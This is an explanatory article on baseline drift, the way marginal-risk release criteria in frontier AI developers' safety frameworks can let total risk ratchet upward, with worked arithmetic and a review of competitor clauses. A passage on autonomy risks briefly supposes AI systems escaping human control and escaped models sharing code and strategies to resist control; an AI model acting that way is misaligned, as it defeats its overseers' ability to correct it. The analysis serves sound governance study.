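# Baseline drift in marginal AI risk criteria as capabilities become public

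## What a marginal risk criterion compares, and how its baseline can move

Baseline drift is the rise in permitted risk that can occur when companies or regulators judge each new artificial intelligence (AI) model by the risk it adds to that of the tools people already have. Several developers of highly capable models, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, have written such comparisons into their policies for deciding whether to release a model and with what protections. Once a model is released, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Many small increases in risk can then add up to a large increase that nobody decided to accept.

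Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds compared with a baseline. The baseline is a stated condition of the world, including the tools available in it. A marginal risk criterion also needs a margin, which is the largest added risk that the developer or regulator will accept.

Suppose a town licenses factories along a river that already carries some mercury. The concentration in the water corresponds to absolute risk, the mercury from one new factory to marginal risk, and the limit in the permit to the margin. The outcome depends heavily on the baseline the inspectors use. If they compare the mercury level expected after the factory opens with the level measured in 1990, factories opened since then have already used up part of the allowance. If they compare it with the level on the day of the application, every applicant gets the whole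 allowance, and the mercury from earlier factories counts as background.

The same choice arises with language models. A developer may worry that a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen. To test this, researchers can give one group of volunteers a search engine and another group a search engine and the model, then set both groups harmless tasks that require the same skills. The difference in the groups' performance is the model's uplift, meaning how much its help improves people's performance at a harmful task. If the first group also gets last year's model, the measured uplift will probably be smaller, even though the new model hasn't changed.

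Developers act on such results through safety frameworks, their published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's survey of its members' practice, describes an "if-then" structure. A framework names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario where that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, watching for misuse and guarding the model against theft. The developer then judges whether the model is acceptable to deploy with its safeguards on. A baseline can enter both when the developer decides whether the model has a dangerous ability that other tools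 lack and when it decides how much protection is enough.

### Where the comparison came from

The term "marginal risk" became widely used in AI policy largely through a dispute about open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters ("weights") of such a model, run it on their own machines and modify it. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host, so the developer can restrict or end access. As summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* recommended considering the risk of open models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies.

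*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that advice into a six-step procedure. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models, and next the defences that exist without them. The last three steps are to present evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The paper's 25 authors came mostly from universities and non-profit groups, though some worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

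Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily a mistaken one. They reached different conclusions in their own two worked cases, so the method does not always lead to a finding of low risk. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent, because open models let non-experts produce images of specific individuals and the available defences were weak.

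A marginal risk criterion addresses whether a risk can fairly be attributed to a model. If an open language model gives accurate information about a pathogen, but the same information is on Wikipedia, blaming the model would misidentify the cause of the danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) puts a similar idea in legal terms, as a "but-for" test of whether the harm would have occurred without the model.

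Another, more practical reason to use a marginal criterion is that the absolute risk from AI is hard to estimate. Regulators in older industries set limits on absolute risk. In United States aviation, as Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers have few past incidents from which to estimate anything comparable. The worst outcomes are rare, and some may be of kinds nobody has foreseen. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about people who might misuse them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that marginal risk is generally easier to measure because a comparison can be informative even when both totals are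 uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel case for organisations that replace an existing process with an AI system. These organisations often cannot score either one against correct answers, because outcomes arrive late or never become known, but they can still compare the two.

The comparison still requires absolute quantities. As Koessler and colleagues point out, heart attacks kill so many more people than sharks do that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse than a 5% rise in shark deaths, so a margin should be stated as added deaths or added probability, not as a percentage of the baseline. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts first estimate each step of a harmful scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimate what the models add. This method is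 hard to apply to dangers that had no earlier form, such as loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, because they have no historical baseline.

Marginal risk has also become a standard of proof in arguments about legislation. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting this bar too high leads governments to neglect harms that are hard to study. Such neglect can also contribute to baseline drift. If a developer treats unmeasured marginal risk as zero and releases the model, that risk becomes part of the baseline. Such gaps in measurement seem to be common. Most current evaluations still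 do not systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### Which world counts as the baseline

Kapoor and colleagues allowed several points of comparison, including the status quo, a more restricted release of the same model, and hypothetical cases. They did not say how the comparison should change as releases accumulate. Read literally, their second step is to assess the risk "absent open foundation models", which would exclude every earlier open release from the baseline. But they also proposed the method as a guide to whether particular model releases add risk as capabilities improve, and an analyst who starts from the status quo will naturally include the open models already in circulation. Even on the literal reading, the baseline includes closed models, which also improve.

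Koessler and colleagues favoured marginal limits for risks that AI makes worse, but observed that the baseline for many of these risks was unclear. It might exclude current AI systems, include only competitors' models, or also include the company's own earlier models. A developer might even count models that it expects competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, and each would be able to argue that its own model adds little risk beyond the baseline.

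A later paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separates a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of developers' policies found that they did not consistently state which one they used. The paper gives "2023-level technology" as an example of a pre-AI baseline, but Williams and colleagues describe a 2023 baseline as one that contains the models available in that year. A rule that names only the year can therefore be read either way.

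Whether a baseline includes AI is a separate question from whether it moves. A rolling baseline includes whatever developers have released so far, so it is always a post-AI baseline. An anchored baseline is fixed to a stated date or condition, and later releases do not change it. It may exclude AI, or it may include the models available on, say, 1 January 2026 and nothing newer. In the second case, the risk that past releases have already created is part of the baseline, but any risk added by later releases is not. Public debate tends to treat the two questions as one, as though the only alternative to a moving baseline were a baseline without AI.

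Some rolling baselines are hard to recognise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive evaluation for open-weight releases that exceed the capabilities of the best closed models. The wording of that rule can stay the same while the capability threshold for this evaluation rises as the best closed models improve.

The Frontier Model Forum presents a serious argument for rolling baselines. Its survey notes that a standard fixed in 2023 could handicap a careful developer when others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. The survey also warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add less than the margin but together add a great deal. This warning carries some weight because the Forum's own members use marginal comparisons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for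 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and calls comparison with every available model inappropriate, because poorly protected models capable of significant harm already circulate widely.

Comparing new systems with the current state of the art need not push risk upwards. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a relative of marginal risk in AI. The resemblance is only partial because GAMAB allows a margin of zero, so each new railway or signalling system must match its predecessors or improve on them. Drift requires a moving baseline and either a positive margin or measurement errors that let small increases through.

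### Risk, measurement and safeguards can move separately

People who say that AI risk standards are drifting may mean that the world is becoming more dangerous, that the measured risk added by each new model is shrinking, or that developers are requiring weaker safeguards. People often discuss these changes together, but any of them can occur alone.

The world's risk can rise while measurements and safeguards stay the same. Laboratory equipment may become cheaper, or a war may give more people a motive for sabotage. AI can also raise the risk without any new release. Williams and colleagues observe that harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, is likely to grow with the number of users. If a model's audience doubles, the harm may roughly double without any change in the model's safeguards or the uplift that researchers measure in a trial.

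A model's measured marginal risk can shrink when its developer starts comparing it with an older AI model instead of web search, even if nothing outside the laboratory has changed. The new figure may be accurate, and for some decisions it may be more useful. But it is not evidence that the model is safer than the old figure suggested, because the two figures measure risk against different baselines.

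Safeguards can weaken while total risk stays level. Suppose a rival has released an equally capable model with no protections, and everyone who wants to do harm is already using it. A second developer that removes its own filters then changes total risk very little. Williams and colleagues argue that this holds only if malicious users know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely, so the case is possible in principle, but a developer should not assume it. A developer may also relax its safeguards even if the measured increment has not shrunk. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic assessed capabilities against a fixed 2023 baseline but reserved the option of reconsidering its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without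 equivalent safeguards.

In the strict sense, baseline drift is a rise in the absolute risk that a rule permits when it applies a margin to a rolling baseline. Actual risk may rise less than the rule permits if developers stop well short of the margin or if defences improve, and it may rise more if developers underestimate what their models add. Open-weight releases make the process one-way because nobody can recall the copies.

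Studying baseline drift requires several kinds of evidence. Arithmetic can show how far a given rule would let risk rise, under stated assumptions about how increments combine. Developers' policies show what they have allowed themselves to do, and their release decisions show whether they have relied on the argument that similar tools were already available. Controlled trials can measure how much uplift depends on the resources available to the comparison group, while measurements of the lag between closed and open-weight models indicate how quickly a rolling baseline can move. Secrecy and export control law has a longer record, since governments have spent decades deciding what happens to a restriction once the restricted information is public. Existing rules that fix a baseline by date or condition can be used to test whether an alternative is workable and what drawbacks it has.

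## The arithmetic of a moving baseline

A margin limits how much risk one release may add. Whether it also limits total risk depends on how assessors set the baseline after each release. Three quantities are enough to work this out: R0, the absolute risk when the rule takes effect; d, the margin; and n, the number of releases since then.

With a rolling baseline, the first release may raise risk from R0 to R0 + d. Assessors then treat the new level as the baseline, so the next release may raise it to R0 + 2d. After n releases, the rule permits a total of

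R0 + n·d.

With an anchored baseline, assessors go on comparing the world with R0. The permitted total is

R0 + d,

however many releases there are. The anchored rule therefore caps the total, while the rolling rule caps only the size of each step.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1.0% a year and the margin is 0.2 percentage points. Developers then release six models, which add 0.15, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.20 points.

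| Release | Risk added (points) | Total risk after release | Highest total the rolling test allows | Highest total the anchored test allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.15% | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.35% | 1.35% | 1.20% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.45% | 1.55% | 1.20% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.65% | 1.65% | 1.20% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.80% | 1.85% | 1.20% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 1.20% |

Every release passes the rolling test, and the risk doubles to 2.0% a year. It would have reached 2.2% if each developer had used the whole margin. The anchored test requires safeguards from the second release on. That model would add 0.20 percentage points of risk but is allowed only 0.05, so its developer must remove the other 0.15 with safeguards. The remaining four models then cannot add any risk, including the third, which would have added the least of all the models.

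The extra risk also recurs every year. At a steady 1.0% a year, the chance of at least one such attack in a decade is about 9.6%, and at 2.0% it is about 18.3%.

These results assume a fixed margin of 0.2 percentage points per release. If the rule instead allowed each release to add 20% of the current baseline, six releases could take the risk from 1.0% to almost 3.0%, because each increase would enlarge the next allowance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. With a fixed margin, risk grows only linearly with the number of releases. Growth becomes exponential if the margin is a percentage of the baseline or if the number of releases itself grows exponentially, and the paper mentions the rising number of models each year.

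AI developers have no agreed unit for d. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to supply one for cyberattacks by translating companies' capability thresholds into added expected harm per year under different release conditions. Its parameter values are its authors' illustrative guesses, and the paper does not offer the result as a basis for release decisions. For AI systems that automate AI research, it proposes instead that analysts measure the pace of progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This may be a good way to detect acceleration, but it cannot cap the total, because a model that stays on the trend passes no matter how far the trend has gone.

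### Two conditions for an anchored ceiling

An anchored baseline gives a ceiling of R0 + d only if assessors count everything developers have released since the anchor date. They might instead compare each new model, by itself, with the world of that date. If every model can do all that its predecessors could, this comparison still captures the accumulated rise, and the sixth model in the example would score a full point. But if one model helps with pathogens and another with attacks on power grids, they might score 0.15 and 0.20 points separately, and both would pass even though together they would add 0.35 points, well over the margin.

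Measurement errors can also accumulate under a rolling baseline. If assessors underestimate the risk added by each release by 0.05 points, a developer can add 0.25 points while appearing to add 0.20. Six such releases could take the risk to 2.5%, or to 1.3% even if the official margin were zero. Assessors with an anchored baseline can avoid this by estimating the whole rise afresh each time, although that comparison covers a longer period and may be less precise. If they add up the old estimates instead, the errors still accumulate. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines may let absolute risk increase undetected, which is most likely when small errors run in the same direction.

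### Why the process is a ratchet

The sums so far do not explain why risk could not fall again as older models go out of use. The reason is that an attacker can choose the most capable model available. If c₁ is the dangerous capability of the first model on some common scale, c₂ that of the second, and so on, the capability available after n releases is

Mₙ = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

A maximum over a growing list never falls. If four successive models score 30, 45, 40 and 60, the available capability goes from 30 to 45, stays at 45 after the weaker third model, then rises to 60.

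This holds only if every model on the list stays available. The developer of a closed model can end access to it, and if that model was the most capable, the capability available to attackers can fall. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can ensure all its copies receive safety updates. The set of models that cannot be withdrawn therefore never gets smaller, and it grows whenever a developer releases a closed model's weights.

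Available capability can rise without a new release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends judging an open-weight model by the most capability a well-resourced group could get from it by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). If people find better ways to fine-tune a released model, its score goes up.

Suppose that risk is a rising function f of Mₙ, the capability of the best model available after release n. Release n then adds f(Mₙ) − f(Mₙ₋₁) to the risk. Adding these increments over all releases cancels the intermediate terms and leaves f(Mₙ) − f(M₀). This sum counts no risk twice and does not depend on the number of steps. A rolling test can therefore block a large jump to a dangerous level while approving a series of small steps to the same level.

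### When an equal model is already public

If a new model is no more capable than the best public one, M stays the same and the measured increment is zero, whatever safeguards the developer uses. Suppose that an unprotected open-weight model gives attackers a capability of 60. Another developer's closed model could also give them 60, but its refusals and filters hold them to 20. If the developer removes those protections, attackers can get 60 from its model too. The maximum was already 60, so any weakening of the safeguards passes the criterion, even with a margin of zero.

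*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* observes that a model that merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal net risk. But a developer that relies on this reasoning gives up some control over its own standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's framework for making the company's risk assessment depend on other companies' risk tolerance. The dependence is complete in the zero-increment case, because the developer's own view of tolerable risk no longer affects the calculation.

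The total risk of misuse stays level only under the conditions that Williams and colleagues set out in their brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Two of these conditions are that attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Both bear on the single maximum, which assumes that every attacker has the same list of models and picks the best one.

Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous. Some will use a famous product that is less helpful to them than an obscure one, and they become more likely to succeed if the famous product loses its safeguards. An open-weight model can also be harder to use than a closed service, since an attacker may need to rent computers and get unfamiliar software working. Suppose that 40 of 100 would-be attackers know about an open model and can run it. If a popular closed service of equal capability drops its protections,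 the other 60 gain access to that capability for the first time. This raises the maximum capability within reach of most attackers, even though the maximum across all public models has not changed.

How far these conditions fail varies by model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which suggests high switching costs. It also says that a skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, which can lower those costs. The zero-increment argument is much stronger for a well-known open model with an easy-to-use unprotected version than for one released last week.

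The remaining condition, that attackers gain nothing from using two models together, fails if the models have complementary strengths. One might be better at planning an operation and the other at writing the software for it. Together, two models with the same overall score could then enable an attack that neither could alone, and the maximum of their separate scores would not reflect this.

Before relying on any of this, a developer must establish that the rival's model is as capable and less protected. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company knows less about a competitor's model. Published test results may exaggerate the model's abilities, and some of its safeguards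 may not be visible from outside. Overestimating its abilities or underestimating its safeguards would make relaxing the company's own protections look safer than it is. Commercial pressure may encourage both mistakes.

Accident risks add up differently because they grow with the number of users. The total is roughly each model's number of users multiplied by its rate of harm, summed over all models. If a company weakens its safeguards, its own users face more harm, so the total rises even when a rival's product is worse. Williams and colleagues say that structural risks, which arise when AI changes institutions and incentives, might also grow with each additional deployment.

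Williams and colleagues consider the zero-increment argument even weaker for autonomy risks, such as an AI system escaping human control. Each system is a separate source of danger. If two independent systems each have a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, nearly double the risk from a single system. They also raise the possibility that escaped models could exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than either was alone.

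### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom" as one of two ways that comparison with competitors could erode safety standards. One developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, and rivals weaken theirs to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Each rival can use the zero-increment argument to justify doing so. A developer can start the race without having adopted a marginal risk criterion or any safety policy at all. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that irresponsible actors might shift the baseline for everyone.

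The "boiling frog" path can happen without such a defector. Each company follows its rule and makes a small concession, as in the six-release example, and total risk rises too gradually for anyone to notice. Williams and colleagues consider both paths plausible, especially if no regulator is monitoring total risk.

Allowing no added risk, and measuring increments accurately, would stop the gradual path but not the race, in which each follower already measures an increment of zero. An anchored baseline would address both paths for the developers that adopt it, because a rival's later release would not count as part of the background. It could not prevent the rival from releasing the model.

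### Krueger's objection and the case of three developers

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, objects to excusing any developer's risk on the grounds that others create similar risks. In a 2026 post for his newsletter, he imagined a laboratory doing experiments that make viruses more dangerous, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. He argued that the laboratory's conduct would not become acceptable if it learned that another was equally careless.

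Krueger counted between three and ten developers of the most advanced models, so one developer's share of the total risk should be roughly between a tenth and a third. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too. He added that developers can satisfy a limit on each step by taking smaller steps while advancing at the same speed, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total goes up by 10%.

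If each of k developers makes m releases a year, and each release may add up to d points of risk, a rolling rule permits risk to rise by k·m·d points a year. With five developers, four releases each and a 0.2-point margin, that is 4 points a year. A developer that splits every release into two doubles its own allowance. Krueger suggested that one could limit the rate at which a developer adds risk, though he had not seen anyone propose it.

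A reader replied to his rough division of the total among developers with a deliberately simple case. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and each has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe enough by then. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Multiplying by the 90% chance that the first system is unsafe gives an 89.28% chance of catastrophe. With only two developers, the same calculation gives 86.4%. The third therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

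The first project adds most of the risk, 72 points, and the second adds 14.4. The third adds little because catastrophe is already so likely by then.

Krueger accepted that his calculation was too simple but replied, correctly, that it is more accurate when risks are smaller. If three independent projects each carry a 1% risk, the total is about 2.97%, and the third project adds 0.98 points, almost exactly a third of the total. He also acknowledged that developers use similar technology, so their failures may share a cause. If one system is unsafe, the others probably are too, so an additional project adds less risk than it would if the risks were independent. However, having more developers may also increase competition and lead all of them to take less care.

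The reply is correct about how much one developer adds, but using such calculations as a general rule creates a serious problem. Each of the three developers can regard itself as the third, because each can take the other two as given, so each finds that it adds 2.88 points. Those contributions total 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the 89.28% risk that the three create together. A regulator with a 3-point margin could approve each developer on the assumption that the other two will proceed, and so approve nearly all of that risk without any developer exceeding the limit.

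If the regulator assessed developers one at a time and counted only projects already under way in the baseline, the first developer would fail the test by a wide margin. But if developers include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, as Koessler and colleagues feared they might, even the first can claim to add as little risk as a latecomer.

Courts have faced a similar puzzle. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could correctly say that the worker would have become ill anyway, so under the "but-for" test, none of them caused the death. Some jurisdictions set that test aside when several parties contribute to a harm, and hold each owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

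### What one developer's restraint can achieve

This leaves open what a company should do when its rivals will not stop. Developers' frameworks include versions of the defence that one company's restraint may not lower total risk, and in some circumstances the defence is correct. If a public model already gives every attacker the same help, a second company's safeguards prevent no attacks. They may still cost money, delay useful products and block legitimate requests. They might even do harm if frustrated customers move to a rival whose product causes more accidents.

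A stronger version of the argument is that a careful developer makes the world safer by taking part. Another reader made this point to Krueger, arguing that people who work on advanced AI at such companies believe they are improving the odds of a good outcome. To test the claim, the three-developer case can be changed so that one developer has a 40% chance of making its system safe, while the others keep their 10%. If all three are equally likely to finish first, the chance of catastrophe is about 79.4%. If the careful developer withdraws, it rises by 7 percentage points, to 86.4%. With these invented numbers, taking part reduces the total risk as long as the developer's chance of making its system safe is above about 19%.

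This is an argument for a careful developer to stay in the field, but it gives little support to one that wants to relax its standards. If the developer's 40% falls to the 10% of its rivals, the benefit disappears and its participation adds 2.88 points again. The calculation also assumes that the developer's presence does not make its rivals hurry. If the developer is only slightly more careful than they are, even a modest increase in their speed could outweigh the benefit.

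Krueger replied that he was criticising the acceptance of marginal risk as a general standard, whatever the motives of particular people. He also observed that when a single project is extremely dangerous, a developer may have little reason to want to go first. He compared this to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which everyone does best by cooperating, but cooperation is worthwhile only if the others can be trusted to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do. Credible assurances about what rivals will do could be enough to change developers' behaviour in a stag hunt, but developers who see large private gains in going ahead regardless would need enforceable limits. In either case, a calculation that takes rivals' conduct as given leaves out the possibility of changing it, as the reader with the three-developer example agreed.

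### What the model leaves out

The drift formula gives only the maximum increase in risk that a rule permits. A release that helps defenders more than attackers would lower the risk, so its increment would be negative. The *International AI Safety Report* allows for this by defining marginal risk as the extent to which an open release would "increase or decrease" a risk relative to the alternatives. A series of such releases would reduce the total risk even as available capability increased.

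Risk also rises less smoothly with capability than a single score suggests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* highlights "bottleneck" capabilities, whose presence or absence most directly determines whether someone can carry out a particular harm. Several releases might improve a model's general knowledge of biology without helping anyone make a weapon, until one supplies the missing laboratory skill. Most of the increments in risk would then be close to zero, and one would be large. A rolling test could catch the large one if assessors tested for the right skill. Drift is a greater danger when risk rises by many small amounts, or when assessors cannot tell which release removed the last obstacle.

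The formula also omits the models' benefits. A society might reasonably accept a rise from 1.0% to 2.0% in return for medical advances or stronger cyber defences, but it would need to weigh those benefits against the full percentage point of added risk. Under a rolling rule, each assessor weighs the benefits of one release against a fifth of a point or less, and perhaps no one makes the full comparison.

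## What developers' safety frameworks say about rivals' weaker safeguards

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The other seven were Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab.

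Few other industries reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Their nearest parallel is from biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may seem to add little risk if several already do. Unlike AI developers, though, those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

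The six companies used the comparison in different ways, as these versions of their frameworks show.

| Developer | Version | Point of comparison | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | A developer that has passed, or will soon pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A developer whose system has dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires in that area |
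| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | The recommended level of security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A world without the model in question | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Currently available tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
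| Amazon | February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools | Whether the model reaches a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks |

Anthropic and OpenAI had full competitor clauses, which let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival's comparable model had weaker ones. Google DeepMind had a narrower clause for security. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the comparison with rivals at an earlier step, when deciding whether a model was dangerous enough to need special safeguards.

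### Thresholds that depend on other models

Meta's framework set thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reached the critical level only if Meta determined that the scenario would not occur without that model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, which people could not already achieve with existing resources, including other companies' advanced models.

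Under such a test, the result can depend on the order of release. If two companies release equally dangerous models a month apart, the first may reach the critical threshold while the second falls below it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test. They also noted that Meta weighed benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below the critical threshold, which might lead it to choose lighter protections. Other companies could then point to Meta's release as a reason to weaken their own protections.

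Under its framework, Microsoft considered a model's uplift beyond "currently available open-weights models", so the baseline would directly reflect new open-weight releases. This comparison was part of a "holistic" assessment that also covered safeguards and the features of society that affect whether a hazard leads to harm. Someone who saw only the final capability level might not know how much it depended on other companies' models.

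Amazon's wording was more ambiguous. Its framework compared models with "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". An assessor could take "existing tools" to mean search engines and textbooks, so that the baseline moves slowly, or to include every chatbot on the market, so that it moves with each release. Amazon could switch readings without editing its framework.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Jide Alaga and Michael Chen found this kind of inconsistency across developers' policies. They recommended that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation is the most demanding because developers would have to estimate aggregate risk, which marginal analysis lets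 them avoid.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members were the same six companies, compared their differing clauses in the survey that warned of "risk creep" and called the choice of baseline an open question. It suggested that developers might commit to safety standards at least as strict as those prevailing in the industry, and share enough information for others to do the same. That could stop companies from undercutting one another on safety, but it would not cap total risk, since the same safeguards may leave more danger around a more capable model.

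### Permission to lower safeguards

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained an exception for an "extreme emergency", in which a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. If AI could help in the defence, Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with government authorities. Williams and colleagues describe this as a precursor to Anthropic's later clause, but the 2023 exception justified taking more risk by the need to stop someone else, not by the claim that Anthropic's own contribution would be small.

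The broader clause of October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The clause no longer required an emergency or a way for Anthropic's models to help. Anthropic replaced its earlier promise to consult officials before acting with a promise to acknowledge the overall risk and press the United States government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic would also keep more conservative safeguards than the other developer. The clause remained in both 2025 revisions.

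OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no such provision. The second, from April 2025, included a section headed "marginal risk". It applied when another developer released a system with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's terms for the levels of danger that require safeguards, without comparable protections. OpenAI could then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but it set several conditions:

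- It must rigorously confirm that the situation has occurred.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were, and the disclosure requirement would let outsiders challenge a decision. But the conditions leave room for drift. OpenAI observed in the same section that a rival's release could significantly increase "the baseline risk" in the world. If OpenAI judges its own change against that higher level, it is using a rolling baseline. The conditions also give no figure for a "meaningful" increase and do not require OpenAI to add up the effects of successive adjustments.

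Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. If OpenAI judged the added risk too small to matter, it could reduce its figure to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. If another company later released a similar model that stopped only 30%, OpenAI could use the same argument to go down to 35%. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer prevents OpenAI from becoming the worst in the industry, but how far it can weaken its safeguards depends on the least careful company.

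Both companies justified their clauses by saying that stricter measures would do little to reduce total risk once a rival had acted. Williams and colleagues suggest that commercial pressure may also have mattered, although none of the frameworks they reviewed explicitly gave it as a reason. They connect the time and money that safeguards require with what Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, called a "high-stakes, global technology race".

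Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not make its safeguards conditional on those of competitors. In the second, from February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in the third version, from September 2025, but still described some safeguards as effective for society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. The remaining statement is about what the safeguards can achieve, not whether Google DeepMind will adopt them.

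Another edit may have loosened the policy. Under the February version, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, Google DeepMind might adjust a model's security level if the model's capabilities resembled those of widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version referred instead to publicly available models with weaker security, so another model's weaker security could be enough, even without a record free of demonstrated severe harm.

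This reasoning is strongest for security against theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a criminal has little reason to steal Google DeepMind's. It is less persuasive if the other model is a closed service whose developer guards its weights badly, because the criminal would still have to steal one of the two models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow the argument about open models. Williams and colleagues read it as letting companies make comparisons with open models when they assess security risks, but consider its position on other safety risks unclear.

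### Anthropic's third version

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions matched levels of capability with required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It also notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a change by the first company to publish one could affect more than its own models.

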